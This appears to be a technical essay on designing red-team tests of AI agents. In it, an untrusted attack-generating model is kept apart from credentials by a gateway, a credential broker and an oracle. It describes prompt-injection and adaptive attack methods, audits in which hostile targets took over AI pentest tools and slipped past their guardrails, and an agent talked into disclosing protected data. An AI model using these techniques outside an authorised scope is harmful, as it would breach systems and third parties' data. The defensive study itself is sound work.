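# Separating attack generation from credentialed execution in tests of AI agents

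## What it means to separate attack generation from execution

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act outside the conversation, for example by sending an email, editing a file or paying out money. Organisations that build or use agents attack them to find their weaknesses, a practice known as red teaming, and they increasingly use a second AI model to invent the attacks. This second model poses a risk because it produces harmful inputs that have to reach a working system, and nobody can guarantee that it will stay within what the test allows.

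A test that separates attack generation from credentialed execution assigns them to different programs. The attack generator, made up of the model that invents the attacks and its surrounding software, holds no credentials (passwords, keys or access tokens) and has no connection to the agent under test. It can only submit proposals to a trusted program called the gateway. The gateway compares each proposal with a written list of what the test may touch, delivers the proposals that pass, and sends a record of everything to a log.

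### Why testing an agent takes a working system

A red team for a chatbot looks for harmful text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses harmful actions as the criterion for agents, and gives the example of an agent that answers politely while leaking data through a tool call. A reviewer who reads only the transcript will miss the leak and pass the agent.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists what agents add to single-turn language models, including long chains of decisions with side effects, tools that come with permissions, and memory and tool credentials that need protection. One of its examples is EchoLeak, a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without any action by the user.

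To test whether an agent will pay out money it shouldn't, a tester needs an account to make the request from, a payment tool that responds, and a database that would record the payment. The tester can then check the database to see whether the attack worked. In the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), a red-teaming platform for agents, a judge inspects the state of the environment after each attack to see whether the malicious goal was achieved. Microsoft's red-teaming tool PyRIT can also score an agent's tool calls instead of its text.

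So an agent test needs working credentials, and something has to hold them.

### One agent that does everything

In the simplest arrangement, the attacking model holds the credentials. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) surveys AI agents for penetration testing, the authorized search for exploitable weaknesses in a system. In many of these agents, a single language model observes the target, plans an attack, calls the tools, reads the results and plans again. In ARACNE, one of the surveyed systems, the model sends its commands directly to a terminal. This design is easy to build and needs no coordination between components. However, T Y and Nath argue that coupling reasoning and action so tightly makes the agent more exposed to hostile input, because a mistake in reasoning leads directly to an action.

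*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve popular open-source tools for AI-driven attack testing. It assumed an adversary who controls the system under test and knows nothing about the people testing it. The tools ran with default settings, except that any optional protections were switched on. In ten of the twelve, the adversary could reach the tester's own machine. Those ten included all three tools without a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) and seven of the nine with one.

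These tools generally had two parts already: an orchestrator, which runs the model and issues tool calls, and a worker, which executes them. Pasquini and colleagues found that the tools lacked segmentation between the parts and limits on what each part could reach. Splitting a testing system in two is therefore not enough, because it also matters which part holds the credentials and what the other part can reach.

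Using two models is also not enough to separate generation from execution. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which one model, Qwen3.5-9B in the default set-up, writes hostile content and a smaller one, Qwen3-4B, plays the agent that must handle it. This separates the attacker from the victim but doesn't settle who delivers the content or with what authority. Some penetration-testing systems also divide the attacker's side into a planning model and an executing model, but hostile input can mislead both, and an executing model that carries out whatever the planning model proposes is a weak check.

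### Following one attack through the separated design

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and can refund up to 200 euros. The shop wants to know whether a customer could persuade the agent to exceed that limit. It sets up a staging copy, a duplicate of the live system in which no real money moves, creates one test customer account and allows 500 attack attempts.

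The shop is the operator, the organisation that configures and runs the test. The target is the refund agent, along with the tools and data it can use. Before the test starts, the operator writes the scope, which lists the systems and accounts the test may touch and the actions it may take. Here the scope covers the staging copy, the single test account and sending customer messages.

The generator receives a description of the refund agent, the rule it should try to break and the results of earlier attempts. It writes a message that a customer might send and submits it as an attack proposal, without acting on the target. A proposal can also be a document, a tool request or a program.

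The gateway treats the proposal as data to check. It checks whether the message is addressed to the staging copy and uses the test account, whether sending a customer message is on the list of allowed actions, and whether any attempts are left in the budget. It rejects a proposal that names another customer's account, whatever reason the generator includes.

If the proposal passes, another trusted component, the credential broker, attaches the test account's login token to the request, and the gateway delivers it. The generator never receives the token. The refund agent then reads the message and may refuse or call its payment tool to pay 350 euros. Throughout, the recorder logs the proposal, the gateway's decision, the delivery, the effects and any refusals.

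The oracle is a check, independent of the generator, that uses evidence to determine whether the attack worked. In this test, it reads the staging shop's payment ledger, and the attack succeeds if the ledger shows a refund of 350 euros. If the agent promises the customer 350 euros but the ledger shows no refund, the attack fails, even if the generator's summary reports success. The generator receives the result, revises the attack and tries again. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* uses a similar loop, which ends when an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

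If a proposal is a program, it also needs a worker, a machine or container that runs the program and is discarded by the operator afterwards. The program, too, can reach the target only through the gateway.

| Component | What it has in the refund test | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack generator | Description of the target, earlier verdicts | Credentials; any route to the shop |
| Gateway | The scope, the count of attempts | Power to widen the scope |
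| Credential broker | The test account's token | A say in which proposals pass |
| Worker | The program it is running | Credentials; any route around the gateway |
| Recorder | The log | Any ability to act on the shop |
| Oracle | Read access to the payment ledger | Write access to the ledger |

The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for the security claims to hold. It includes the gateway, broker, recorder and oracle, as well as the software that keeps the generator and the workers isolated. The main advantage of the design is that the generator is outside this set, so the shop can use one without first establishing that it is well behaved.

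### The older ideas behind the design

Operating-system researchers faced a similar problem when people who didn't trust each other began to share computers. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, two of which matter most here.

Least privilege means that every program and user should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects that a privilege has been misused. The generator doesn't need a login to write a persuasive customer message, so it doesn't get one. The test account can ask for refunds but cannot access the shop's administration pages.

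Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." In the refund test, every action must pass through the gateway's check, and no other route can exist. Saltzer and Schroeder extend the rule to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when engineers like to bypass checks for convenience. The rule also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Stored decisions are suspect under this rule because permissions can change. If the shop removes an action from the scope halfway through the test, the gateway must stop honoring any approval it saved earlier for that action.

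The gateway derives from the reference monitor. Anderson (1972) described the reference monitor in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine. Under a reference monitor, the system checks every reference that a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of authorised references. Anderson required the mechanism that does this to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. A commercial operating system of the day failed these requirements because it was too large, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and because most of it ran with the memory checks suspended.

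The size requirement makes it hard to use a language model to decide what is in scope, because nobody can analyse a large language model completely. Anderson's panel insisted on analysis because, in its view, "tiger teams", the red teams of the time, could reveal flaws, but a system's security remained unknown when they found none. The same applies to the refund agent if all 500 attempts fail, and to a gateway that nobody has yet managed to get around. The concept also has limits, since it assumes that the system has reliably identified its users and that other measures protect the hardware and the communication lines.

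A checker can also do harm even when every individual check works. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Administrators gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could collect usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

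Hardy argued that the compiler acted with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which to use for each file. His solution was the capability, a token that both identifies an object and grants access to it. If the user gives a program a capability for the user's output file, the program can't accidentally apply its own broader permissions to that file.

The gateway in the separated design is a potential confused deputy, because it acts on the generator's proposals with the broker's credentials. If the broker held an administrator's login and the gateway filled in whatever account name the proposal contained, the generator could reach any customer's account without ever seeing a password. Tying the credential to the one test account prevents this. The refund agent is also a deputy, since it spends the shop's money in response to a customer's message, and the test is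 partly meant to detect that kind of confusion.

The closest precedent for the whole arrangement is privilege separation (which is different from Saltzer and Schroeder's "separation of privilege", the idea of a lock that takes two keys). *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) applied it to OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login. Before that, one mistake in OpenSSH's code could give a stranger control of the machine. Provos and colleagues split the program into an unprivileged part, which handles all the network traffic, and a small privileged monitor. When the unprivileged part needs an operation that requires special rights, it sends a request to the monitor, which validates the request before carrying it out. To get a digital signature, for example, the unprivileged part sends the monitor the data to be signed and receives the signature, but never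 the signing key. The broker treats the generator in much the same way, but is stricter in one respect. In OpenSSH, the unprivileged part gains the user's own rights after login, whereas the generator never gains any rights.

After the split, about two thirds of the code, counting outside libraries, could run without privileges, and measurements showed no significant loss of speed. Several serious flaws that others had found in OpenSSH would no longer have given an attacker control of the system. However, an attacker who takes over the unprivileged part can still send malformed requests to the monitor, so the interface between the two needs careful auditing. The split also doesn't stop the attacker from opening network connections on the local machine. This second gap is serious for an attack generator, which must be confined as well as denied credentials.

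### Where trouble can come from

T Y and Nath describe three boundaries in an AI penetration-testing agent. The model boundary lies between the language model and the software around it, and someone who tampers with the training data crosses it. The context boundary separates trusted instructions from everything that arrives from outside during operation, including the target's responses. The execution boundary separates generating text from taking actions in the world. The separated design puts its check at the execution boundary and leaves the other two unguarded, accepting that the generator may be a compromised model or may have read malicious input.

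That helps clarify what the separation can do about four sources of trouble: the generator, the target, the operator and the trusted components.

A generator may propose an out-of-scope action because it has misread its task, because the action looks like the quickest way to succeed, or because someone has tampered with the model. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which deals with checking the actions of attack-testing agents before they run, notes that the harm from a single out-of-scope action falls on a third party. When generation is separated from execution, an out-of-scope proposal is only text until the gateway delivers it, and the check does not depend on why the generator proposed it.

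The target may send back hostile content even when the operator owns it, since a staging copy may contain reviews or messages that strangers wrote. One response is to warn the model. *ATOBench* (2026), a benchmark in which targets return misleading evidence, instructs its agents to treat every response as untrusted evidence and not as a command. A warning works only as long as the model heeds it. Pasquini and colleagues instead assume that the model will behave arbitrarily and maliciously, and they design the system to keep the damage small. Separating generation from execution also limits the damage, because a misled generator has no keys to leak and no route to any system. The generator can still be deceived. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a comparable gateway for agents in general, states that the gateway neither stops the model from being fooled nor detects planted text. In the refund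 test, a fooled generator could waste its 500 attempts and miss a real weakness.

Separating the attack generator from the credentials does not protect against an operator with bad intent. The gateway enforces whatever scope it is given, so if an operator adds somebody else's shop to the scope and has a login for it, the system will carry out and document an attack on that shop. Any protection has to come from controls on who may run such a system.

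The separation also does not remove the risk of a compromised or misconfigured trusted component. It reduces the number of components that have to be right but makes each one matter more. A typing error that puts the live shop's address into the scope can turn test refunds into real ones, even though every check passes. Deliberate compromise is worse. *aiAuthZ* concedes that an attacker with full control of the gateway's host defeats its design, and that someone with enough privileges to rewrite the entire audit log could do so unnoticed unless the operator had stored a fingerprint of the log elsewhere.

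## Confining the attack generator

An attack generator without credentials still runs on somebody's machine and reads text that came from the target. Confinement limits what the generator can reach and what it can pass on. Much of the evidence that it needs such limits comes from Pasquini and colleagues' June 2026 audit of twelve open-source attack tools, cited earlier for the number of testers' machines at risk.

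### What the audit found

Pasquini and colleagues assumed careful operators who wipe each worker after use and change any default passwords. Even so, the adversary, who controlled only the target, could reach secrets in eleven of the twelve tools. These included keys for paid language-model services and, in some tools, logs of earlier tests, which can contain other organisations' passwords and unreported weaknesses. In ten tools, the adversary could plant something that remained after the worker was wiped. In all twelve, the adversary could take over the worker and use it to attack unrelated systems, and those attacks would appear to come from the tester.

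In 180 automated runs, covering ten of the tools and six leading models of the time, the adversary gained a first foothold by running its code on the worker 97.8 percent of the time. In the other four runs, the model declined to start the test. All the runs used rebuilt versions of the tools in a common framework, against hostile targets that the researchers designed, so the exact rate may not carry over to other set-ups.

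The number of full takeovers of the tester's machine is less certain. Pasquini and colleagues put it at eight in their text but mark nine in their summary table, plus a tenth tool, RedAmon, where the adversary reached only the machine's network. Their list of individual escapes has full escapes for five tools and a partial one for RedAmon. Three other tools have no sandbox to escape, and adding them to the five full escapes gives eight. The ninth tool, PentestGPT, has a mark in the summary table but no entry in the list, so eight is the safer figure.

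All four authors work at Cracken, which sells an AI-based platform for testing organisations' defences, so their employer has a commercial interest in a finding that popular free alternatives are unsafe. They give the exact version of every tool, so others can check their results. Many of the flaws are in the configuration, such as which folders two containers share, and readers can confirm those from the published code without repeating any attack.

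The audited tools attack websites and servers, while a generator that only writes customer messages puts much less at risk. It still has the same weakness, because it also reads replies from a target that may be hostile. Pasquini and colleagues treat deliberate manipulation as the worst case of a problem that can also arise by accident, since a planning error or an invented fact can lead a model to the same destructive action.

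### Why the guardrails failed

Seven of the tools had guardrails, all of which failed. Some allowed only listed programs or blocked listed commands, two checked whether an action was in scope, and one checked its model's input for hostile instructions.

RedAmon's guardrail has the common fault of checking what the attacking model requests but not what the worker then does. It has a list of about 150 sensitive domains, such as those of governments and banks, that the tool must leave alone. A filter checks the list when the operator sets up a test, and a language model reviews each of the attacking model's tool calls during the test. Nothing monitors the worker's network traffic, so once the adversary's code is running on the worker, it can send traffic that bypasses both checks. The tool's interface wouldn't show this traffic, and the operator would have to read the worker's raw system logs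 to find it.

This is a failure of complete mediation. The guardrails covered one route to the outside world and left another open, so a better filter on the first route would have failed too. Logging only the generator's proposals would have missed the takeover, so the recorder also needs to log what leaves the worker.

Pasquini and colleagues draw three requirements from this. The operating system should enforce the policy while programs run, instead of a filter predicting violations from the wording of commands. Enforcement should apply to the worker itself. And only the user should be able to change the policy, or approve a change that the model suggests.

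### An architecture that expects a hostile worker

Pasquini and colleagues assume that an adversary will eventually run arbitrary code on the worker. They base the rest of their proposed architecture on what that code could then reach.

The worker holds no secrets, and the operator should treat anything inside it as public. This is a minor restriction, because the audited workers didn't need the secrets they exposed. Many tools ran the worker in the same container as the orchestrator, which runs the model. RedAmon put them in different containers but gave both the same internal key, which gave access to the stored conversations of every user on the platform. If a tool on the worker needs a key, the request should go through the orchestrator, which holds the key and doesn't share it with the worker.

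The worker and the orchestrator also get separate networks and file systems, with only the necessary ports open between them. The audit found that AIRecon's worker could connect over the network to an interface on the tester's machine that required no login, which led to a full takeover. In PentestGPT, a shared folder let the worker alter settings that the orchestrator later loaded.

The design limits necessary communication to two channels. The orchestrator uses one to send commands and receive their output, which it must handle as hostile data. The other carries artefacts (files such as reports) from the worker to an isolated directory. Because files have only one route, the operator can inspect them or require a person's approval in one place. This helps protect the operator, since a file that looks like a useful result can do damage when somebody opens it on an ordinary computer.

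An egress proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic must pass through, sits outside the worker and blocks any destination that the policy rules out. The orchestrator stores the policy, so a compromised worker can't edit it. With these controls in place, Pasquini and colleagues see little benefit in policing individual commands inside the worker.

A few tools need more privileges than an ordinary container has. A port scanner, for example, which finds out what services a machine offers, needs low-level network access. Several audited tools granted extra privileges to the whole worker, sometimes far more than necessary. The proposed design puts the scanner in a separate privileged worker where the model can't run its own code. The model can only set common scanning options, through an interface that leaves out any option that would make the scanner run scripts.

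Pasquini and colleagues base their proposal on observed failures and don't report an attack on a finished implementation. They concede that a compromised worker can still misuse any destination the proxy permits, and that nobody has a reliable automatic way to keep hostile text out of an agent's long-term memory.

This architecture needs one change to fit an attack generator. Its orchestrator runs the model, stores the policy and holds the secrets. In the separated design, the software that runs the model belongs to the untrusted side, while the policy and the secrets move to the gateway and the credential broker. The generator's software usually still needs a key to call its own language model. As with the worker's tools, a trusted component adds the key to outgoing requests.

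### Text in a named slot

Confinement also depends on what the generator is allowed to output. In the most restrictive setup, the operator marks one place in the target's environment, such as the body of an email or a product review, and the generator supplies only the text that goes there.

*GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacking model this way. The attacker may edit the text of a single website before the defending agent reads it, or replace a single tool output, such as the contents of an email. Programs then check which model succeeded. In *Agent Against Agent* (2026), the attacker fills a placeholder in a tool's output. After each failed attempt, it receives the result, writes an analysis of the failure and supplies new text.

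A slot is enough for attacks that consist entirely of content the agent reads. This covers much of prompt injection, which hides instructions in content that an agent processes. A slot doesn't allow attacks in which the attacker answers the agent's questions or decides where to plant the text. The generator can work with little feedback. *AutoPI* (2026), an automated method for finding prompt injections, only sends inputs and observes the transcript and the outcome, so it also works against models that other companies host.

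Here the gateway only has to enforce a length and a format and insert the text so that it can't spill into neighbouring fields, such as the email's recipient. It doesn't have to screen the text for harm, since the test needs harmful text. The operator should still consider who else will read it. A hostile review is harmless to the public on a staging copy of a shop, but on the live site it could reach other customers' agents.

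Restricting an attack generator's output doesn't confine the generator itself. The attacker in *Agent Against Agent* produces only a paragraph of text, but it is an agent and runs a small program to fetch the context for each round. A generator like that needs the isolation described above.

### A program replayed in a fresh container

Some attacks take many steps or depend on code running alongside the target. The generator can supply a program for these attacks, which trusted software then runs without the generator's involvement.

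*MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) used this method to measure how well five coding agents find weaknesses in 13 Android applications. Each agent had two hours and could submit one program per run, either a malicious app to install on the victim's phone or a script that acted remotely through a low-privilege account. The evaluator rebuilt the phone and the application's server from scratch and ran the program there. Hidden checks then tested for damage, such as a changed record on the server.

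A malicious app had to pass a permission gate, which rejected any permission that an ordinary user-installed app couldn't have. It then had a hard time limit of 60 seconds, or 180 when the evaluator regraded a saved program. Scripts had ten minutes. The evaluator supplied no credentials at replay. A program's own report of success didn't count towards the score.

A program can respond to the target only in ways the generator planned for, because the generator can't change the program while it runs. The generator therefore needs a lot of information in advance, and its programs often fail. Out of 500 runs, 124 triggered a check and 317 produced a program that ran without triggering one. The other 59 could not be scored, mostly because the generator submitted no program or ran out of time.

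To give the agents this advance knowledge, Zhang and colleagues provided a live laboratory with a running copy of the application, a terminal and a login. The replay is well isolated from the generator, but the laboratory is not. In the half of the configurations where agents could read the source code, they also had unrestricted network access. This is reasonable in a benchmark of skill, but an operator who wants to keep the generator away from every copy of the target would have to do without the laboratory and accept weaker programs. A compromise is to put the laboratory on its own isolated network, with dummy data and a login that works nowhere else.

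Replay also requires checking the container rather than the program. The container for remote scripts had access to the phone, which a remote attacker shouldn't have. Zhang and colleagues noticed this and audited all 44 successful remote runs. In 38 the script had used only the server, in two it had read information about the device, and in four it had operated the app on the phone. They reran those four without the access and got the same results. The excess access therefore didn't affect the findings, but they needed an audit to establish that, and a gateway shouldn't grant such access.

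### An interface limited to permitted operations

A generator can also act through an interface that offers a short list of operations. It chooses an operation, fills in the parameters and receives the result before choosing the next.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind for comparing automated red-teaming services, with 10 independently developed agent applications and 46 attack scenarios. Each scenario specifies an application, its initial state, a security policy, a violation for the attacker to cause, the limits on the attacker and an oracle. The limits, which closely resemble the scope, cover the attacker's role, the interfaces and operations available to it, and the number of interactions. The benchmark presents the operations to the attacker as tools with explicit parameters. Adapters translate between these tools and four existing services,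 including PyRIT.

One scenario uses Shopware, an online-shop system. The attacker plays a third-party seller who wants a buyer's agent to email out the buyer's account and order details. The seller can submit a product review but cannot read the orders. When the attacker calls the review operation, the interface submits the text with a seller's access rights. The test software makes the review visible, then starts the buyer's agent, whose task is to read reviews and summarise recent orders. Preparing the shop and inspecting the outcome require administrative access, which Zhou and colleagues keep separate from the attacker's interface.

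In other scenarios the attacker talks to the agent and receives its replies, as in the two published case studies, which both used the red-teaming service Promptfoo. Against Letta Code, a coding agent, Promptfoo used all ten of its permitted messages and obtained no credential, although the agent's technical answers gave it new pretexts for asking. Against Clawith, an office assistant, it was allowed five messages. Clawith refused at first, later accepted an unverified claim that the request was authorised, and disclosed all three protected details in the fifth round. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have recorded a success for the defence. These are single runs with particular models, so they show what an interactive attack can elicit but give little evidence of how often it would do so.

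Because every step arrives as a structured request, the gateway can check the operation, the account and the running total against the scope before anything happens. The weak point is the design of the operations. An operation that accepts any web address or any customer number restores much of the freedom that the interface was supposed to remove. The tests will also miss any attack that needs an operation the designer didn't think of.

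### A live shell in a disposable worker

At the permissive end, the generator gets a command line on a worker and can enter any command. Most of the tools in the audit by Pasquini and colleagues work this way. A shell can express nearly any attack that software can carry out, and the generator receives each command's output immediately, so it can explore an unfamiliar system and adjust its attack based on the results.

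The gateway can no longer usefully approve actions one at a time, for the same reason that RedAmon's guardrail failed. Instead, it has to control the traffic leaving the worker. An egress proxy that filters by destination can enforce the part of the scope that lists systems, but it can't enforce limits on which account a request uses or whether the request reads an order or refunds it. To enforce the whole scope, the gateway has to interpret the application's requests and check each one as it leaves the worker. This amounts to building the limited interface at a lower level, with more room for error.

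Giving the worker a shell makes sense when the test is meant to find unknown routes into a system and the operator owns everything the worker can reach. It is hard to justify when testing an agent that strangers can only talk to.

### How the target's output can steer the generator

Every form of handover except a single blind attempt returns something to the generator, and the target can influence what is returned. Warning the models that their environment was untrusted did little to help in the audit, where the adversary's code still reached the worker in nearly every run.

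The surrounding software can make this worse by obscuring who wrote each piece of text. STRIX did best in the audit overall, and was the only tool from which Pasquini and colleagues could extract no secrets. But it used only markers in the text to separate the worker's output from the user's instructions, so a compromised worker's output could look to the model like a message from the user. A generator's software should keep the target's replies in a separate, structured field. This prevents a reply from passing as a user message, though the model may still believe what the reply says.

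Hostile text can also outlast the test. Some tools keep memories or reusable instructions between sessions, and an adversary who gets text into them can influence later tests of other targets. Pasquini and colleagues suggest having a person approve new reusable instructions. Memories change too often for a person to approve each change, so they recommend carrying as little as possible from one operation to the next. An attack generator would therefore keep the notes it needs to improve during a test and delete them afterwards.

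Confinement deliberately leaves one channel open, because the generator's text goes to the target. If the generator has information about weaknesses it found at another company, a hostile target could prompt it to reveal them in its next message, and the gateway would treat that message as ordinary and in scope. The rule that everything in the worker is public should therefore also apply to any information the generator has, so it should receive only what the target's side is allowed to have. Information can also leak from the target to the generator. If an attack succeeds by making the agent reveal a secret, the agent's reply will pass that secret to the generator, so the secret should be a planted dummy.

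### What is lost when feedback is cut

An operator could avoid all this by returning nothing, or only the oracle's verdict of success or failure. A bare verdict leaves the target almost no room to plant an instruction. Either choice weakens the attacker, and several recent experiments indicate roughly how much.

*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks. Fixed attacks succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 percent of the tasks. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts and revise after each, the rates rose to between 30.66 and 95.41 percent. In *IterInject* (2026), which refined attacks against four models, 616 of 635 successes came after the first attempt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences with low failure rates against fixed attacks failed up to 50 percent of the time against adaptive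 ones, although that figure comes from 40 cases selected for being vulnerable.

These comparisons exaggerate the value of feedback, because the adaptive attacker also gets more tries. *CoER* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of feedback by giving the attacker at most three attempts on each of 1,187 cases, with or without information about what its earlier attempts had done. Without feedback, the attacker's success rate fell by about 9 percentage points to 29.57 percent, roughly three quarters of its rate with feedback. The test used a single trained attacker against one fairly small model, and three attempts leave little to learn from, so the loss could well be larger over hundreds of attempts.

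The attacker's budget by itself affects how often attacks succeed. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87 percent of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66 percent at the maximum budget. The attacker couldn't see the model's reasoning in those tests. Attacks were stronger when it could, so the kind of feedback matters as well as the amount.

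A verdict alone can also give the attacker no useful feedback. *RAISED* (2026) describes an adaptive attack on several defended models. Against most of them, the attacker's score stayed at zero throughout, so the attacker could not tell promising attempts from hopeless ones. *RAISED* rightly declines to count this as evidence of robustness. An operator who returns only verdicts risks the same outcome against any reasonably careful target, and could easily mistake it for a good result.

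On balance, it's better to return useful feedback and rely on confinement to limit the harm. A misled but confined generator can at worst spoil a test, which is recoverable. A generator that gets too little feedback may also spoil the test, and nobody would notice.

### A form of handover for the refund test

The refund test from the previous section, whose scope allows only customer messages, shows how these considerations play out.

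| Form of handover | What the generator would submit | What the test would miss | What the gateway would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in a named slot | One message for a new conversation | Persuasion over several messages | Length and format |
| Replayed program | A script that sends messages | Changes of plan based on the agent's replies | The script's permissions, running time and every request it sends |
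| Permitted operations | One message at a time, in a new or existing conversation | Attacks through anything other than messages | Operation, account and remaining attempts |
| Live shell | Commands | Very little | Every request that leaves the worker |

The best choice is an interface that permits one operation, sending a customer message. Talking the agent past its 200-euro limit may take more than one turn. As in the Clawith case, the agent might refuse at first and give in later, for example by accepting a claim that a manager had approved the payment. A test with a single slot would not detect this failure. A script could send several messages, but whoever writes it would have to predict the agent's answers, while a language model can read each answer before writing the next message. A shell would add a worker to isolate and traffic to inspect, just to test powers that no customer has.

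If each delivered message counts as one attempt, the 500 attempts allow 50 conversations of ten messages, each as long as the Letta Code run. The operator might want more, because an unauthorised refund requires changing something in the application. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks of that kind were much harder than attacks that only had to influence an answer. Against Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, they succeeded 7.90 percent of the time, compared with 40.57 percent for attacks on answers.

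The generator should get the agent's reply to the customer and the oracle's verdict as feedback. A real customer sees the reply and would notice the money arriving, so this matches the attacker the shop is worried about. If no attempt succeeds, the operator can repeat the test and also show the generator the agent's reasoning, which makes it a stronger attacker than any customer. The extra text gives the agent more opportunity to mislead the generator, but the confined generator can still only output another message.

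The interface misses attacks that arrive by other routes. Zhou and colleagues include a Shopware scenario in which the attacker tries to get an unauthorised refund through invoices and notes that the merchant's agent reads. The refund agent looks up orders, so a note on an order could influence it in the same way. To test this, the operator would add order notes to the scope and give the generator a second operation that fills in the note on one test order. The gateway would then start an ordinary refund request, so that the agent comes across the note while handling the request.

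## Checking and delivering attacks through the gateway

The generator in the refund test submits one customer message at a time. Each submission is a short structured request that names an operation, an account and a conversation, and contains the text to send. The gateway has to deliver that text only once and keep the generator within the scope.

### From a proposal to a decision

The gateway first parses the proposal into named fields and accepts only those the operation needs. Repeated fields are a particular hazard because, if a request names two accounts, the gateway may check one while the shop acts on the other. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gateway for business agents that refuses repeated fields, unknown fields and malformed text. Such strictness does little to hinder a test, because the generator can correct the request and submit it again.

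Next, the gateway rewrites the request in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and one way of writing each value. Each request then has only one representation, and the gateway can compute its digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the request changes. The gateway shouldn't tidy the attack text, since unusual spacing or characters may be part of the attack. KedgeFlow's format also leaves the characters inside a text value unchanged.

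The third step is to find out where the request would go. A name such as "staging shop" stands for a network address that can change, and the server at that address can redirect a request elsewhere. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes redirects and name lookups as common ways for an aggressive testing agent to reach an out-of-scope machine. The gateway should therefore do the lookup itself, connect to the address it has checked, and check any redirect as a new request. It should also check names inside the application, since these can be reused. KedgeFlow gives each resource an identifier that distinguishes it from an earlier resource with the same name. This would matter if an employee deleted the test account and someone else later registered its username.

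A request can also contain more than one destination, as an email with a CC line does. *Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking procedure for AI penetration testing that rejects arguments hiding a second target, but it does this after the scope check. Checking for hidden targets first is safer, because the scope rule then covers every destination in the request.

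The gateway can now compare the request with the scope, using ordinary code that returns yes or no. Some scopes are awkward to write as code, such as "all our servers except staging, and only one part of the main one". For these, *Calibrated Decision Models* proposes a trained model that estimates the probability that a newly discovered system is in scope and passes doubtful cases, such as a score of 0.55, to a person. The paper argues that this model, unlike a chatbot, always gives the same answer to the same question. However, it could give the same wrong answer every time. The model would be more useful before the test, to point out ambiguous entries to the person writing the scope.

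The last check is the budget, which for customer messages is a count of deliveries. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* doesn't count refused requests, so that an attacker can't use up the allowance with bad ones. An attack test needs a separate limit on refusals, because otherwise the generator could keep submitting variations until one got through a gap in the rule.

Programs need a time limit as well. Noumi and colleagues describe a scan that usually took less than an hour but once took six because one tool had no limit. They derive a formula for the limit by assuming that run times follow a Pareto distribution, in which most runs finish quickly and a few go on almost indefinitely. The smaller the distribution's shape parameter α, the more common the long runs are. If v is the value of a finished run and c is the value of a minute of machine time, the best limit is αv/c minutes. Waiting another minute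 is worthwhile as long as the chance of finishing in that minute, multiplied by v, exceeds c. Under a Pareto distribution, that chance is roughly α divided by the minutes already spent, so it falls as the run goes on. If a finished run is worth 60 minutes of machine time and α is 0.5, the gateway should stop the run after 30 minutes. The operator has to estimate α for each kind of program, and still needs a time limit for the whole test because many short runs can add up to a long test.

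### One approval for one delivery

If the proposal passes, the gateway issues an approval that covers that exact request and works only once. In KedgeFlow, this approval is a signed grant that lists the caller, the action, the target, every parameter and an expiry time. The agent holds the grant and presents it with the request, and the gateway refuses the request if any parameter differs from the grant. In an attack test, the approval can instead stay on the trusted side, and the generator never needs to see it.

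Each grant draws on a single-use allowance in a database that all the gateways share. To use an allowance, a gateway changes the allowance's status from unclaimed to claimed in one indivisible step. If two gateways try at once, the database processes them in order, and the second attempt fails because the allowance is already claimed. He and Yu prove that at most one attempt can claim each allowance, provided that every delivery requires a claim and nobody restores an older copy of the database, which could make used allowances valid again.

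After claiming the allowance, KedgeFlow's gateway obtains a credential for the target, checks that the policy still permits the action, and then sends the request. If the credential doesn't arrive or the policy has changed, the allowance is still used up. This occasionally wastes an approval, but claiming the allowance after delivery would give another gateway time to send the same request.

Sometimes the gateway receives no response to a request and can't tell whether the target acted on it or never received it. Resending the request could produce a false result in the refund test. Suppose the agent issued a legitimate refund of 180 euros after the first copy. A second copy might produce another 180, and the ledger would show 360 euros going to a customer whose limit was 200. The attack would appear to have worked, even though the gateway caused the overpayment by resending the request.

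KedgeFlow's gateway records such an outcome as unknown, counts the allowance as spent and doesn't resend. A later query can establish what happened but can't trigger another delivery. In the refund test, the operator's software could look for the message in the staging shop's conversation history. Even if the message isn't there, a delayed copy could still arrive, so He and Yu require protection against late effects before anyone issues a new approval. Recovery is easier in an attack test than in a live business because the operator can discard the attempt, reset the shop and start a new conversation.

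To test these mechanisms, He and Yu made 6,560 attempts, many of them simultaneous, to claim 82 allowances, and exactly 82 succeeded. In a test of the full path, 32 simultaneous calls carried the same approval. The target made one change, and the gateway refused the other 31 calls. In another test, the target made a change and then returned an error, as if the response had been lost. The gateway refused a second call for the same action, even though the caller had given it a new identifier.

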